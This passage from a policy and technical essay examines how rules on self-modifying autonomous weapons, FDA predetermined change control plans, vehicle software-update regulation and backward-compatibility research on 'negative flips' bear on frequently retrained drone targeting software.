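| A server retrains the detector every night and updates the drones under a standing order | Unclear whether an old order counts as intervention | Allowed, if a standing order counts as authorisation | Allowed unless the result is unlawful |
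| The drone adjusts its detector in flight to recognise striped trucks | Barred if the change is significant | Barred unless someone authorised it | Allowed unless the result is unlawful |
| The drone adds vans to its targets | Barred | Barred unless someone authorised it | Barred only if attacking the vans would be unlawful |
| The drone learns to break off attacks on ambulances | Barred if the change is significant | Barred unless someone authorised it | Allowed |

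No wording of the clause covers retraining by people, because the system is not modifying itself. A state could accept the strictest version and still send its drones a new model every two weeks. This boundary is sensible because retraining leaves people time to test the new model and reject it, but the clause does not require them to do so. Protection against careless updates has to come from the separate clause on reviewing modifications and from national rules on testing.

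The text does not settle whether a drone that learns in flight to recognize striped trucks has changed its mission parameters, and the in-flight case is the one that matters most. The mention of real-time machine learning suggests that the drafters would say it has. They would have good reason, because a detector that accepts more objects as trucks changes what the drone will attack, even if the order still says "military truck". A developer could argue that the target type, search area and time limit are all the same, and that the drone has only become better at finding what it was sent to find.

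The nightly server is the most likely of these cases. Engineers could automate every step from new footage to new weights, and a commander could approve the arrangement once, in the spring. By autumn the drones would have received about 150 versions that no person had examined. A standing order might well count as authorisation, but the officer who signed it could not have anticipated the effects of version 150 any better than those of a weapon that learned in flight. If advance approval of any future change is enough, the requirement for a human becomes a formality. Türkiye's reading covers only functions within parameters that people have already authorised. It leaves open whether a person may authorise new parameters without knowing what they are.

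It also matters whether the server is part of the weapon. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components, while the adopted report describes a combination "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new phrase is looser. The old one covered components the weapon needs to work, but not, for example, a weather station that only supplies useful data. Under the new phrase, sensors and computers that contribute to an attack may count even if the weapon could fire without them, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

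Under Sari's reading, a server that selects footage, retrains the detector and sends it to the drones could be part of the weapon system. An overnight update would then be a modification "by the system", and the clause would apply. Under the older reading, a developer could say that the server is outside the weapon and that the drone merely received new software from it. One word in the definition could determine whether the rule covers the kind of self-change that armed forces are most likely to adopt.

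The imaginary pilot's drone falls outside the clause in any case. The chair recorded an understanding that specifying a category of targets does not exclude a weapon from the definition if the system itself determines what to attack within that category. Specifying a particular group of targets that the attackers have chosen is different, and a pilot who puts the cursor on one truck has been more specific still. The tracker could therefore learn throughout its final approach without coming under a rule written for weapons that choose their own targets. This is reasonable while the pilot watches the screen, but less comfortable when jamming cuts the video and the tracker, still blending in new frames, moves from the truck to the van behind it.

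### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group had finished its work with a set of elements that could go into an instrument, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with them. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text had risen quickly, from more than 40 to more than 70 by the March session (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complained that the final report did not reflect all the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient foundation and called on states to adopt a negotiating mandate in November. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027.

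The conference ended on 21 November without that mandate. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia blocked formal negotiations among the 128 countries, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so one opponent would have been enough to block the mandate.

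The clause on mission parameters therefore remains a line in an expert report, and its supporters also lost a related provision. The December text said that states shall refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed the corresponding paragraph in September, which Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted. As a result, the rules on self-modification mainly address how a state uses a weapon it has already built.

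The ICRC argues that states should act before such weapons spread, and cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before armies had used them widely. The precedent suggests that states can act early, but a ban on weapons that learn in use may be harder to enforce. Doctors can recognise the injuries a blinding laser causes, whereas a drone that learns in flight looks the same as one whose software is frozen. Telling them apart would mean inspecting the drone's software or flying it repeatedly under controlled conditions. Türkiye stated before the report's adoption that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

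## The case for allowing change within limits set in advance

A commander who in the spring approves a server that retrains a weapon's software every night cannot know what the 150th version will do in the autumn. Opponents of self-changing weapons conclude that nobody should approve this. Supporters of the middle position would approve it in advance only for versions that seek the same targets and pass the same tests, and a person would have to decide about any other version. Israel made a similar argument at the CCW when it defended updates within constraints that people set beforehand.

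The best argument for this position is that commanders can plan without knowing exactly how the latest version performs. Suppose testers guarantee that every version of a truck detector released this year will find at least 800 of 1,000 military trucks and mistake no more than 50 of 10,000 civilian vehicles for them. A commander can plan with that guarantee, and a lawyer can judge the worst case it allows, even if neither has seen the latest version. Strict freezing gives the commander exact figures for one version, but drift can make them wrong. A looser guarantee that testers renew every week is then more useful.

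Limits also save reviewers' time. Senior officials and lawyers would examine the limits once and then examine only the versions that fall outside them. Without agreed limits, busy reviewers will probably decide informally that most updates are too small to look at.

### From version number to rollback

Many developers write version numbers in three parts, such as 4.2.1, and raise the first part only when users may have to change how they work. A drone maker could raise it only when a version leaves the approved range. Similarly, under *UN Regulation No. 156*, which covers vehicle software updates, carmakers must change a software identifier when an update needs a new or extended approval. The testing company UL Solutions gives the example of steering software, whose identifier begins with RX79, after the UN's steering rules. A drone's version number is unreliable if the developer picks it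 before testing, because retraining that looks like a small repair may change where a tracker fails. Even from an accurate number, a pilot can learn only that the version is inside the approved range, so a notice has to explain what changed.

A signed record shows which version each device runs. The developer computes a hash of the finished model file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and the drone refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. A technician enters the drone's serial number and the hash in a register. An enemy can't easily get a doctored model past this check, and after a mistaken strike investigators can find out which model a destroyed drone carried. The signature proves who made the model but doesn't show how well it works. The register also goes out of date whenever a technician at the front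 loads a version from a laptop without reporting it.

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that testers run on every version to find what has got worse. The test becomes a gate if no version can be released without passing it. The gate needs a separate limit for groups such as ambulances, since the retrained detector in the earlier example would have passed a gate based on totals. A gate can't catch faults on scenes missing from its test set, such as those with this month's camouflage.

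Running the new version in the background can help with that. It receives the same live video as the old version, and a computer records what it would have marked, but nobody sees or acts on the results during the trial. Developers then study the scenes where the two versions disagree. This should be fairly easy for the Avengers model in Delta, because the video already passes through a central system. It is much harder on a small drone, whose cheap chip may have no room for a second model and whose records are lost on impact. Developers could replay the video that reached the pilot, but it stops when jamming starts, so it leaves out the part of the flight that last-mile targeting is meant for.

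Testing a new tracker on recorded footage has a further problem, because a tracker steers the drone and so determines what the camera sees next. If the new tracker would have turned left at the trees where the old one flew straight on, the recording can't show what the camera would have seen after the turn.

In a staged release, a few units get the new version before everyone else. They can find faults that appear only with real hardware, bad weather or tired pilots, but they may still miss rare ones. If a new fault ruins one flight in 50, a unit that flies the new version 30 times has a 55% chance of never seeing it (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Developers will also tend to choose skilled crews they already know for the early release, and these crews may cope with a fault that would defeat a new pilot. The other units keep flying the old version, which creates difficulties when units work together.

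Monitoring means measuring performance after release, for instance by counting how often the tracker loses its lock. It suits Zvook's microphones, which stay in place and keep sending data. The evidence from strike drones is much more selective, because a unit gets full video from flights with a clear radio link and little from flights the enemy jammed. A version that fails mainly under jamming could therefore appear to work well.

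Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is quick if the drone stores that version, because a technician can then switch without a network. But the order to switch still has to reach the unit, and it comes too late for drones already in the air.

### Plans for medical devices

American medical regulators already approve changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a significant change to an authorised device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a 2022 law created an exception by letting manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in an application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

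The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer describe each planned change, explain how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and assess the risks, including the cumulative effect of all the changes. The August 2025 edition keeps this structure. The agency wants the changes to be limited in number, specific and verifiable, and they must keep the device within its intended use. For devices that update automatically, it suggests "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of updates.

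If a version misses its criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, which leaves some room for retrying until a version passes. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally makes its device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it.

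The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical cases. In one, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity, the share of real cases the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it starts. The plan contained no test for this improvement, so the manufacturer must apply again before claiming it. In another case, software that examines photographs of skin may run on new phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not with a heat-sensing camera. A drone maker could write almost the same rule for its own cameras.

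Few manufacturers have used the option. As Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Only 72% of those plans had all four elements the researchers looked for in public records. The researchers suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some manufacturers may not update often enough to need a plan, but Ukrainian drone makers do update often.

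At least one plan has worked as intended. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall accuracy on patients who were not in the training data, and do no worse than the previous version on subgroups of patients. These tests are a good model for a truck detector with separate limits for ambulances and buses. But this is one case, and the count of 43 plans doesn't show how often manufacturers have used them or whether the updated devices served patients better.

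### Certificates for carmakers

Vehicle regulators approve a company's procedures and let the company make the first judgement about each update. Under Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the regulator can withdraw it. The regulator also tests a vehicle to check whether the manufacturer does what its documents describe.

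For every update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the functions it may affect and whether it changes anything the vehicle's approval depends on. The manufacturer must also keep an auditable register of software versions and check that the update is compatible with the last known configuration of each target vehicle. Before installation, it must be able to tell users what will change, and afterwards whether the update succeeded and what changed.

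Some of this would transfer easily to ground robots such as DevDroid's. A vehicle must have enough power to finish an update and, if necessary, undo it. If an installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This rule wouldn't help if an update installed correctly but made the vehicle steer badly, which is the more worrying case for a learned model.

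Regulators are still working out details. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists questions about the software identifier from NTSEL, a Japanese testing laboratory, in March 2026, and a proposal from five European countries in May to amend the regulation. If specialists still have questions about how to label versions after five years, armed forces should expect trouble with labelling too. These documents do not show whether cars have become safer.

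For a military buyer, a certificate for procedures suits a company like ZIR, which fits one kit to many drones and would otherwise need a plan for each. The certificate doesn't limit what a new AI model may do, so a weapon that selects its own targets also needs a stated range of permitted behavior.

### The Political Declaration and American weapons rules

The main international text on military systems that keep changing is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that the declaration's guidelines are not legally binding. The first version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called for monitoring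 "self-learning or continuously updating" systems to ensure that critical safety features had not degraded. The final text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on states to ensure this "through processes such as monitoring".

The new wording lets a state choose something better than monitoring, such as a check that stops a bad version before a unit uses it, but it also lets a state choose something weaker and claim to comply. How much the clause protects depends largely on what counts as a critical safety feature. The function that lets a pilot abort an attack surely does. But a state could argue that a detector's ability to tell an ambulance from an army truck is ordinary performance, in which case the clause would not protect it.

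The declaration also asks states to give military AI explicit, well-defined uses. Together, the two measures amount to rough limits on change, under which the uses stay fixed and the safety features get no worse. However, the declaration sets no numerical limits and leaves each state to judge its own systems.

American weapons policy contains a version of this idea with slightly firmer limits. Directive 3000.09 already ties senior officials' approval to what they reviewed, and program managers write the criteria for new operational tests. A manager who made those criteria exact, for example by requiring new tests if the detector finds fewer than 80% of trucks, would have something close to an FDA plan.

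### Who sets the range

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, observe that companies benefit from describing their planned changes as broadly as the FDA will permit. In medicine, a regulator that doesn't sell or use the device can reject a description that is too broad. Armed forces buy, approve and use the weapon themselves, so any objection has to come from within them. The drone maker wants a wide range of permitted changes because every change outside it means weeks of delay, and a brigade under attack probably wants a wide range too.

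Independent testers are therefore best placed to set the limits, with lawyers deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable and pilots advising on which errors they can catch. The limits should also depend on the system. Zvook's limits could allow for new types of drone, since the worst result of a bad update is a missed or false alarm that people can check against radar. The limits should be much narrower for a drone that attacks vehicles without confirmation.

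Whoever sets the limits must be able to keep them in place. The FDA expects a manufacturer that wants to change its plan to submit the new plan for review. Without a similar rule, a programme office whose new version failed a test could loosen the limit.

### Stating a range for a learned model

The range has to describe the model's inputs, outputs and uses rather than its weights, because a tiny change to every weight may reverse thousands of decisions, and large changes may cancel out. Inputs and uses are fairly easy to list, as the FDA's rule about phone cameras shows. Outputs are harder, because a limit on errors applies only to the kinds of error that testers thought to count.

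*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes another difficulty. Plans of this kind, which the European Union may adopt for medical devices, cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them. The problem looks worse in war, since few developers can have planned for something like zebra stripes.

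Planners only had to expect that the enemy would change the look of its trucks. A plan could then permit retraining on new paint, nets and branches for every vehicle type already on the list. A new type of vehicle would fall outside the plan and need a separate decision, even if the need was urgent. Advance approval therefore works much better for restoring existing abilities than for adding new ones.

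A vague range would avoid this difficulty but remove most of the protection, because permission to "improve recognition of military vehicles" would cover almost any change. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider defined in advance don't need a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

### Small changes that add up

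Even exact limits can fail if testers compare each version only with the one before. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, in which each new drug is almost as good as the last but the tenth is much worse than the first. Feng and colleagues simulated it for diagnostic software, using a rule that accepted a version if it was better on at least one of two measures and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated.

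The same steps would have the following effect on a detector that marks trucks for a pilot and starts at 90% on both measures.

| Version | Military trucks it marks | Civilian vehicles it leaves unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 3 | 86.25% | 90% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 80% | 80% |

After less than four months of weekly updates, the detector would miss twice as many trucks and raise twice as many false alarms, even though each update stayed within the limits.

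In the simulation, accuracy consistently crept down when the rule compared each candidate only with the last approved version. Rules that compared each candidate with every earlier approved version controlled this decline. They would reject the table's version 2, which is worse than the original on both measures. A rule that compared candidates only with the original did about as badly as approving everything when the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better.

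The FDA recommends comparing each version with both the original and the last one. That would prevent the decline shown in the table, but a detector that had improved from 80% to 90% could still fall most of the way back before either comparison stopped it. Comparing with all earlier versions prevents this, but the stricter rules require more evidence and so hold back some good updates. As a result, comparing only with the last version gave the best average accuracy in the run with alternating good and bad periods.

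Chance errors accumulate too. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable version, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). Feng and colleagues deal with this by giving the developer an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and the developer gets it back after a set period, so a developer who submits versions more often faces a stricter test for each. The rule is sensible, though it would be unpopular with a company that updates every week.

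These methods assume that conditions stay roughly the same. Feng and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to control errors when the ranking of versions changes often, because old data no longer predict the next period. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) raises the same problem with earlier guarantees. An enemy that keeps changing its camouflage creates these conditions. Testers could rerun every earlier version on the newest footage before each release. This would take little more than computing time and might show that version 3 performs better in snow than version 9.

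Another kind of creep doesn't show up in accuracy figures. Each version might keep its 90% accuracy but fail on a few scenes that its predecessor got right. After ten versions, much of what a pilot knows about how the software handles tree lines could be wrong, though no version broke a limit. To prevent that, testers would have to compare each release with the version on which the crews last trained, and limit how many scenes the new release may get wrong that the older one got right.

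## How a more accurate model can make the team worse

To limit how many scenes a new version may get wrong that an older one got right, testers need a way of counting them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a score that they called compatibility:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

If the old version is right on 800 images and the new one is right on 740 of those, compatibility is 740 ÷ 800, or 92.5%. The other 60 images are negative flips, which the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They can go unnoticed when overall accuracy rises, as happened with the ambulances in the earlier example.

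For software that works alone, advocates of fast updates are right that a net gain in accuracy is an improvement, even though every new model makes some new mistakes. The dispute is about software that works with a person who has learned when to check it.

### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose an operator has to say which of 1,000 drone images show military trucks. Open ground appears in 800 of the images and tree lines in the other 200. The old detector is right on every open-ground image and wrong on every tree-line image, so its accuracy is 80%. The operator has learned this, so they accept its answers on open ground and judge the tree-line images without its help, getting 180 of the 200 right. Then an update raises the detector's accuracy to 85%, and the operator keeps working the same way.

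| | Open ground (800 images) | Tree lines (200 images) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector alone | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Old detector with the operator | 800 | 180 | 980 |
| New detector alone | 740 | 110 | 850 |
| New detector with the operator, habits unchanged | 740 | 180 | 920 |

The updated detector gets 50 more images right, but the team gets 60 fewer right. The detector improved only at the tree lines, where the operator ignores it, and its new errors are all on open ground, where nobody checks it.

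Better operator habits would hardly help. Suppose the operator is right on 90% of any images they examine. Trusting the new detector everywhere would give 850 right answers out of 1,000, and examining every image alone would give 900, so the old habit is still the best simple rule. Even an operator who knew which 150 images the new detector gets wrong, and examined only those, would reach 985, five more than before the update. The new detector makes fewer errors, but they are harder to work around because they are mixed in with its correct answers, whereas the old detector's errors were all in one place.

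A different update with the same 85% accuracy would have done no harm. If the new detector had still classified all 800 open-ground images correctly, along with 50 of the tree-line images, its compatibility would have been 100% and the team would still have scored 980 on the first day.

The example also assumes that the old detector would have kept performing as well as it did, which is often false in war. If the enemy repainted its trucks and the old detector's open-ground score fell from 800 to 600, the operator who kept it would score 780, and the flawed update would be much better. Once the old detector's open-ground score drops below 740, the update is better even if the operator's habits don't change. A unit deciding whether to install an update therefore needs to know how the old version performs now, as well as how it performed when it was released.

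### An update in the middle of a game

The loss in the example comes from arithmetic. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* tested whether real people lose in this way, using the assembly-line game in which online workers accept or replace the advice of an AI called Marvin.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the workers played 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin kept failing on the same kind of object. For the second, it failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, for instance small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For the third, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right. The researchers compared all three groups with workers whose Marvin never changed.

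Workers who got the compatible update earned more than those who got no update, while workers who got the incompatible update earned less, even though it made Marvin more accurate. The scores of this second group fell after round 75, then levelled off as they learned the new pattern.

The pay rules make this result less surprising. Players earned 4 cents each time they accepted correct advice, so a player who knew exactly when Marvin failed would average 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the last 75 rounds, the update was worth at most 15 cents to such a player, while accepting a single error cost 16 cents.

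So the experiment is good evidence that a more accurate model can make a team worse, but the size of the loss depends on the penalties the researchers chose. They set a high penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. A high penalty suits a drone strike, where accepting a wrong answer may kill people and checking takes seconds, but it suits Zvook's microphones less well because a false alarm there does little harm.

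### Which errors people can learn

Workers recovered from the incompatible update because Marvin's new errors followed a rule. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues varied the rule to find out what makes errors learnable, with 25 workers in each condition.

Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also earned less when each object had more visible features, which gave them more possible explanations to rule out. A narrower rule helped, because it left more objects on which they could safely trust Marvin. They could still learn a rule when Marvin failed on only 85% of the objects the rule covered, though less reliable rules were harder to learn. They barely improved once Marvin also made random errors outside the rule.

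The researchers removed workers whose scores fell in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who were not trying. This is common practice with paid online workers, but it probably also removed some who were trying and learned slowly, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

The 60 new errors in the 1,000 images could hurt the team temporarily or permanently. If they all involved trucks parked beside one kind of building, an operator could learn to check those images, but if they were scattered, the operator would probably never find a rule for when to check. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers who have two models of similar accuracy to choose the one whose errors are easier to describe, and to consider it even if it is slightly less accurate. The evidence for this advice is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper, notes that little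 earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Later experiments

An update can change a model's explanations as well as its errors. Some systems show the reasons for a recommendation, for instance by listing the features that counted most towards it, and these can change even when the recommendation does not. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, isolated the effect of changing explanations in two experiments with online workers, who judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. Halfway through, the researchers changed the explanations by different amounts for different groups but gave every group the same recommendations.

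Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, but there was no reliable evidence that the change affected how often they took the advice. In the loan task, where people had some knowledge of their own, how much they said they trusted the model and how satisfied they were rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed about loans.

The portrait-matching experiment found almost the reverse, since its participants could not tell when the model had changed but behaved differently with the newer one. Together, the two results suggest that asking soldiers what they think of a new version is a poor way to find out how it has affected them. Users may also disagree about what has happened. In a diary study after their experiment, Mohanty and colleagues found that people using the service for real work formed different folk theories about the models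 behind it.

People also tend to expect updates to be improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a simple software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent switched to a new way of playing, which could be better or worse. Participants tended to think their corrections had helped, even though the researchers had told those who compared the two versions that updates could make things worse. They judged the updates more accurately when they watched the old and new agents side by side in a situation where the two differed most.

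Those participants had a personal reason for optimism because they had supplied the corrections. A pilot who receives a new tracker from a company has no such stake. But the pilot has heard that the new version is better, and it usually is better on average, so the same mistake seems likely. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points to another risk, that users will defer to the newest version because it is the newest or because they are tired.

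A bad update can also make people too suspicious. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment in which watching one AI behave harmfully made people distrust AI systems in general, more than watching one person behave harmfully made them distrust other people. If that holds for trackers, a faulty release could lead a pilot to stop using other software that works well.

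The largest body of evidence, 106 experiments pooled by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, complicates the whole argument. People working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). In one example, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55% and the two together 69%.

A team like that has little to lose from an incompatible update. The person was already making the results worse, so a more accurate model would probably help no matter how many old cases it got wrong. The loss in the 1,000-image example depends on an operator who is much better than the detector at tree lines and knows it. Some soldiers are in that position, since a pilot can recognise a truck in zebra stripes even if the model was never trained on one. But when an analyst accepts nearly every yellow box in Maven, the team's results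 depend almost entirely on the model's accuracy.

### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers can reduce negative flips during retraining. Ordinary training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each image, the loss L is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. The old version's answers play no part in it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* sets out an extra penalty:

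new loss = L + λ × D

Here D equals L if the old version got the image right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses λ. At λ = 0 training is ordinary, and at λ = 1 every image the old version got right counts double. In the 1,000-image example, the extra weight would push the new detector to keep the old version's accuracy on open ground before improving at the tree lines.

To see how many new errors ordinary training introduces, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The second model was always more accurate overall, but its compatibility with the first ranged from 40% to 76%, depending on the task and the type of model. A military developer would probably see much higher compatibility, because a model trained on only 200 examples gets many cases right by luck, and its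 successor can't be expected to repeat those answers.

As the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, and then the loss grew. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary by members of the team, concludes that developers can at least choose a more compatible update without a significant loss of accuracy. Two other penalties, which encouraged the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, did worse, partly because the old model was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

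The compatibility score counts all of the old version's successes equally, whether or not anyone relied on them. If the old detector was right on 20 tree-line images and the new one gets them wrong, the score falls, but an operator who never used its tree-line answers loses nothing. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) therefore gave more weight to the kinds of case that a particular user meets. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user, though it made the trade-off slightly worse for a few. The paper tested the method on stored data such as students' answers to exercises, so the result doesn't show that any person performed better.

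### What fewer flips cost

Later researchers have focused on image classifiers, which are closer to a drone's detector. Negative flips are especially likely when developers add categories, because the model has to fit more groups into the same space and the boundaries between them move. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, after adding categories to a small network.

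| Training method | Error on old categories | Error on all categories | Old-category images that flipped from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 28.40% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| Copying the old model only where it was right (PCT-KL) | 27.73% | 32.69% | 8.09% |
| Copying the combined answers of several models (ELODI) | 27.28% | 32.13% | 7.61% |
| Favouring the old categories' boundaries (MPT-KL) | 24.68% | 32.76% | 6.09% |
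| A variant of the same method (MPT-LM) | 25.46% | 34.12% | 6.02% |

The second and third methods use distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's answers. The fourth and fifth, which Ricci and colleagues devised, add a bonus to the scores of the new categories during training and remove it afterwards. With the bonus, the model can get the new categories right without learning them firmly, so it has to distinguish the old ones more clearly. Distillation from both the old model and an ordinary retrained model then limits the loss of accuracy on the new categories.

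MPT-KL produced a third fewer flips than ordinary retraining, with about the same overall error. But its error on the old categories was almost four percentage points lower, so its error on the new categories must have been higher. In a military system, the new categories may be the reason for the update. A brigade that asked for a detector that could find jamming antennas might receive one that preserves its pilots' habits with trucks but is worse at finding antennas than an ordinarily retrained model.

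ELODI reduced both flips and overall error, but the developer has to train several models first, which takes computing power and time. That may not matter for a monthly release, but it matters more to a small drone company trying to adapt to new paint within a week.

Another approach is to keep the old model and choose between the two models' answers case by case, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes in its review of these methods. In the 1,000-image example, using the old detector on open ground and the new one at tree lines would give 910 right answers without any help from the operator. The drone would need room for both models on its chip and a way to choose which answer to use. Choosing is easy when terrain determines which model is more accurate, but it becomes hard when nobody knows where the new model makes errors that the old one didn't.

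### Whether language models still have negative flips

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested five updates within families of freely downloadable language models, such as Llama and Qwen. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the new versions missed 24.7% to 29.3% of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly. The range was 10.1% to 25.4% on programming tasks and 2.6% to 55.2% on mathematics. In the worst case, an updated model from the French company Mistral failed 248 of the 449 problems that its predecessor had solved on a mathematics test, even though its overall score rose by 1.8 percentage points.

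Some of the flips may reflect luck more than lost ability. If a model answers a question correctly six times in ten, two runs of the same model would show a negative flip 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). Sheng and Lu avoided random variation by making each model always choose its most probable next word, but a small change can still flip the result when two answers are almost equally probable. Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a stricter method in which each version answers each of 2,000 questions ten times, and a change counts only if it is larger than chance would explain. Testers of a drone's detector could do something similar with many slightly different frames of the same truck.

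Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they reported, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The gain came from a small set of programming problems, where the method repaired five of 17 flips. The gains were small because sending a question back discards the new model's answer even when it is right. The new model's confidence predicted flips well among questions the old model had answered correctly, but only weakly among all questions, and in the field nobody knows in advance which of the old model's answers are correct.

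All these models are small and date from 2023 to 2025, so they are much weaker than the ones the Pentagon now buys. Stronger models have less room for flips, because a model that is right on 98% of cases can have flipped on no more than 2% of them. But there is no obvious reason for flips to have stopped on tasks that are still hard for the newest models. The remaining errors of a language model inside Maven may also be harder to catch than the old ones, because people who see 98 good summaries in a row have little reason to check the next two.

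### From online workers to soldiers

None of these experiments studied soldiers at work, and soldiers' jobs differ from the experimental tasks in ways that could make an incompatible update either more or less harmful. Marvin's players had no skill at the task and no way of learning it, so they depended completely on knowing when to trust Marvin. A drone pilot can see that the box on the screen is around a bus, so an incompatible update should be less harmful to pilots than to players, at least when the picture is clear and there is time to look. A planner who approves a strike every few seconds has little time to check the target, and so depends on the system more like the players did.

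Other differences make the soldier's position worse. Players did not have months of experience with the old version to overcome. They could replace Marvin's advice with a perfect answer whenever they liked, while a pilot's own judgement is fallible and takes time. The game had one update, while a unit may get a dozen in a year. But players worked alone, whereas soldiers talk to each other, and a warning from one crew can save the rest from discovering a fault separately.

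The games can show that the effect exists and that features such as scattered errors and heavy penalties for mistakes make it larger. They can't measure how much a particular update would hurt a brigade's performance. A trial could do that by having experienced crews work through the same recorded missions with the old and new versions in random order. The crews would have to judge each scene themselves, which the assembly-line game deliberately leaves out.

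The speed of recovery is the hardest result to carry over from the games. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* concludes that team performance drops after an update and eventually returns to its earlier level as users revise their mental models. In the game, recovery took fewer than the 75 rounds left after the update, and users saw the correct answer after every round. Recovery may be slower if early impressions persist. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which an overconfident system led people to make poor decisions about when to rely on it, and they kept making them after the system's confidence became accurate. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates inertia from learning in people's stated expectations of AI. An operator who has not begun to revise a belief may need different help from one who is revising it slowly.

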